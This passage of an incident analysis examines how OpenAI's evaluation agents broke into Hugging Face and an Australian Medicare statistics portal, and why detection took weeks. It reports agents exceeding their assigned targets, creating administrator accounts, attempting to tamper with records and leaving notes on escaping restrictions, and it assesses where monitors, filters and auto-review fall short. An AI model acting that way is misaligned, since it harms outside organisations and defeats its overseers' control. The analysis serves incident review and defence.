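| What led OpenAI to search its logs? | Not established | An alert from its monitoring tool on 19 July |
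| When did the companies first speak? | On or around 20 July | 17 July, as customer and supplier, then 20 July about the agents |

The accounts differ on two dates. One difference may just be a matter of definition, since a customer's enquiry on 17 July is not the same as a warning about a company's own agents. The other difference makes the delay longer. Satter and colleagues wrote that at least a week passed between the first troubling behaviour and OpenAI's realisation, but by OpenAI's dates it was 73 days from the first failed attempt in May. Neither correction weakens the article's central finding that OpenAI discovered the intrusion late.

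The reporters' sources also described notes about escaping OpenAI's restrictions that an agent had left, apparently for later versions of itself, which fits the message board. A single source claimed that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, but this remains unconfirmed. OpenAI says that some agents tried to tamper with their records, but that no attempt it observed changed the logs its monitors read. Both statements could be true, because disconnecting a monitor is different from altering a log.

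OpenAI staff had seen parts of the behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, before the events of 19 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) accurately describes the failure as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them.

There is little independent evidence about those earlier signs. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but their brief covered only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That excluded the observation in May, the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, and the discovery on 19 and 20 July. Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in how they look.

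### Records that could have shown it sooner

The earliest chance to notice the incident was in the package store's log. If OpenAI had allowed agents only to download from the store, the first file they wrote there on 20 April would have broken that rule, 82 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face. The rule would have been easy to check because it depends only on the type of action, but it would have raised false alarms if other research work had a good reason to write to the store. Because many workloads shared one login, the log alone might not have shown which agent was responsible.

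A second log, from the gateway that gave some research tasks internet access, could also have helped. On 26 May, it recorded an agent using somebody else's login token to write a file to Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion, but it was worth investigating either way.

Agents also created two administrator accounts on the evening of 26 June, and responders didn't find unauthorised access of this kind until 5 July. A daily check of the store's administrators against an approved list would have revealed the accounts by the evening of 27 June, the day of the port sweep alert. Seeing both findings together might have changed the advice to let the test continue, because a hacking test could explain a port sweep but not new administrators on a shared company system.

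The most informative record was probably the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI was already using a monitor to analyse such text from its internal coding agents, but monitoring had focused on coding, not on research tests. When OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning from one training run, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, while more serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent should not have shared, had risen sharply. Counting messages would have shown almost no change, so a person or an automated system had to read them to detect the rise.

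OpenAI also found a way to choose which sessions to read first. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to join the message board. A filter that needs little compute could therefore have sent long sessions on unsolved tasks to a reviewing model. OpenAI worked this out only afterwards, but it could have identified the unsolved tasks from earlier test results. Similarly, a company's support agent that has failed several times to find a missing order is more likely to try something unusual than one that found it immediately.

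Hugging Face might have found evidence in its record of outgoing requests. A program that agents installed on some of its servers collected new commands every five seconds. The destination looked harmless because the commands were in a dataset on Hugging Face's own site, but requests this regular can still stand out. The company would need a baseline of each server's normal requests, since many legitimate programs also check for updates at fixed intervals.

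### Would OpenAI's usual safeguards have raised the alarm?

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its public products would have recognized the agents' activity as unsafe. It had switched off or never applied these safeguards because it wanted to measure what the models could do. The claim covers several safeguards that do different things.

The first is a set of filters that detect and block dangerous cybersecurity requests. OpenAI says they would have flagged the agents' high-risk output in ExploitGym. That is believable, but ExploitGym's tasks require attacks, so the filters would presumably also flag an agent that attacked only its assigned target. The filters would have prevented the test from running properly without identifying which agents had gone beyond it. If a company used a filter like this to find overreach during legitimate security work, it would have high recall and very low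 precision.

In preliminary experiments, OpenAI also found that the standing instructions and surrounding software of its products could reduce the rate at which a model attacked systems outside its task to less than 1% of the original rate. This is evidence of prevention, not detection, and the word "could" suggests a favourable result rather than an average. If 20% of sessions had involved such attacks before, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 in every 10,000. These remaining attacks matter when agents share what they find, because one successful agent could post its method for the others.

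The most relevant evidence comes from auto-review, which uses a second model to check tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. OpenAI applied it to sessions from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session tested. This is a stronger result for detection than it sounds, because a single flag may be enough to make someone stop a session. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions it tested, how it chose them or how many harmless actions auto-review flagged. That last number matters because a reviewer that flagged every action would catch all the dangerous ones. Auto-review might also have missed the first notes in the package store, since the agents wrote them with ordinary permissions.

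OpenAI's boldest claim is that its current monitoring would have raised the alarm more than a day before the intrusion, but OpenAI describes no test of this. Agents had been on the internet for just over three days before the first disclosure at Hugging Face, so an alarm could have come more than a day before the intrusion and still long after the agents got out. Such an alarm would have left time to stop the intrusion if someone had acted on it.

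The alert of 27 June is a reason for doubt, because it came two weeks before the intrusion and didn't prevent it. Staff must now pause the work unless they can disprove an alarm, and this rule may matter as much as the new monitor. The June alarm was real, so the rule might have changed the decision to let the test continue.

The rule will be hard to follow if false alarms are common, because staff would have to disprove each one quickly or pause harmless work. False alarms are likely, since OpenAI acknowledges that the line between cheating and a clever shortcut is hard to draw in training. OpenAI gives no false positive rate, so its results support the claim that the safeguards would have flagged this incident but don't show that staff could have picked it out from everything else the safeguards flagged.

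### The Medicare statistics portal

Three weeks before the intrusion into Hugging Face, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November.

The agent, which somebody had asked to research medical spending, first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, between about 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June, it got into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created and read back a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients'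 records, personal information or credentials, or that it had deleted anything or kept its access.

OpenAI was the first to notice the incident, up to 54 days after it happened. Its security team had recorded it internally by 12 August, after a review of what OpenAI called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The review found the evidence in records of past runs, so the evidence must have existed throughout. Until then, either nobody had read the relevant record or nobody had recognised what it showed.

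That record could have triggered an alarm before the agent reached the portal. The agent had already tried to get non-public data from the institute, which research on medical spending doesn't normally require. A model reviewing the session as it ran could have compared the failed attempt with the task and stopped the agent. An alarm that morning would also have warned OpenAI that its agents were breaking into other organisations' systems, 22 days before the intrusion into Hugging Face.

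OpenAI then took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, 83 days after the access. (The total is 84 if counted from the US date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the notice.) A review of that size may have produced many cases to verify, and OpenAI had to work out what the agent had read. But in July, OpenAI had reported the flaw in its package store to the manufacturer one day after discovering the compromise. Earlier notice would have let Services Australia start closing the weakness sooner, before anyone else could use it.

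The notice was easy to miss. OpenAI emailed it at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September to a public address for reporting security problems. The cybersecurity team at Services Australia found it during a "daily sweep" of the inbox at 2.12 p.m. on Friday, 35 and a half hours after it arrived. Staff began checking the weakness on Monday and confirmed it on Tuesday 15 September, five days after the email. The agency has a round-the-clock security centre, but the timeline first mentions its analysts on Monday night. An automatic rule that forwarded reports of a break-in to the centre might have saved most of that time.

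News also spread slowly within the government. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

Services Australia's confirmation came 88 days after the access. Detection took up to 54 of those days, notification at least 29 and handling five. Instant handling would have shortened the total by only about 6%, while noticing the incident on the day it happened could have cut it by more than half.

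Services Australia does not appear in the timeline before the email arrived, most likely because the agent caused none of the usual symptoms. It came in through the portal's public interface without an account or password, so there was no unusual login to detect. It apparently stayed for about an hour and deleted nothing. Unlike OpenAI's package store, the portal didn't fail, so nobody had to inspect and repair it. The test file was one possible clue. Public requests should rarely create new files on a website that only reports statistics, so a program that reported unexpected files on the server might have revealed the agent the same morning.

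The table shows the delays in both incidents. Times are in UTC for OpenAI and Hugging Face, and in Australian Eastern time for the Medicare portal.

| Incident | Delay | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | From the agents' first note to staff seeing the message board | 12 May | About 26 May | About 14 days |
| Hugging Face | From that observation to OpenAI beginning to shut down the test | About 26 May | 19 July | About 54 days |
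| Hugging Face | From the port sweep alert to the shutdown | 27 June | 19 July | 22 days, with a break in testing in early July |
| Hugging Face | From the first disclosure to Hugging Face noticing | 11 July | Probably 13 July or later | Nearly two days or more |
| Hugging Face | From the first disclosure to the last recovered action | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 14:14 | 58 hours |
| Hugging Face | From the first disclosure to OpenAI linking it to its agents | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
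| Hugging Face | From the final alert to OpenAI beginning to stop the test | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37 | 5.5 hours |
| Medicare portal | Detection: from access to OpenAI's internal record | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Medicare portal | Notification: from that record to OpenAI's email | By 12 August | 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Medicare portal | Handling: from the email to staff seeing it | 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | 35.5 hours |
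| Medicare portal | Handling: from staff seeing it to confirming the weakness | 11 September | 15 September | 4 days |
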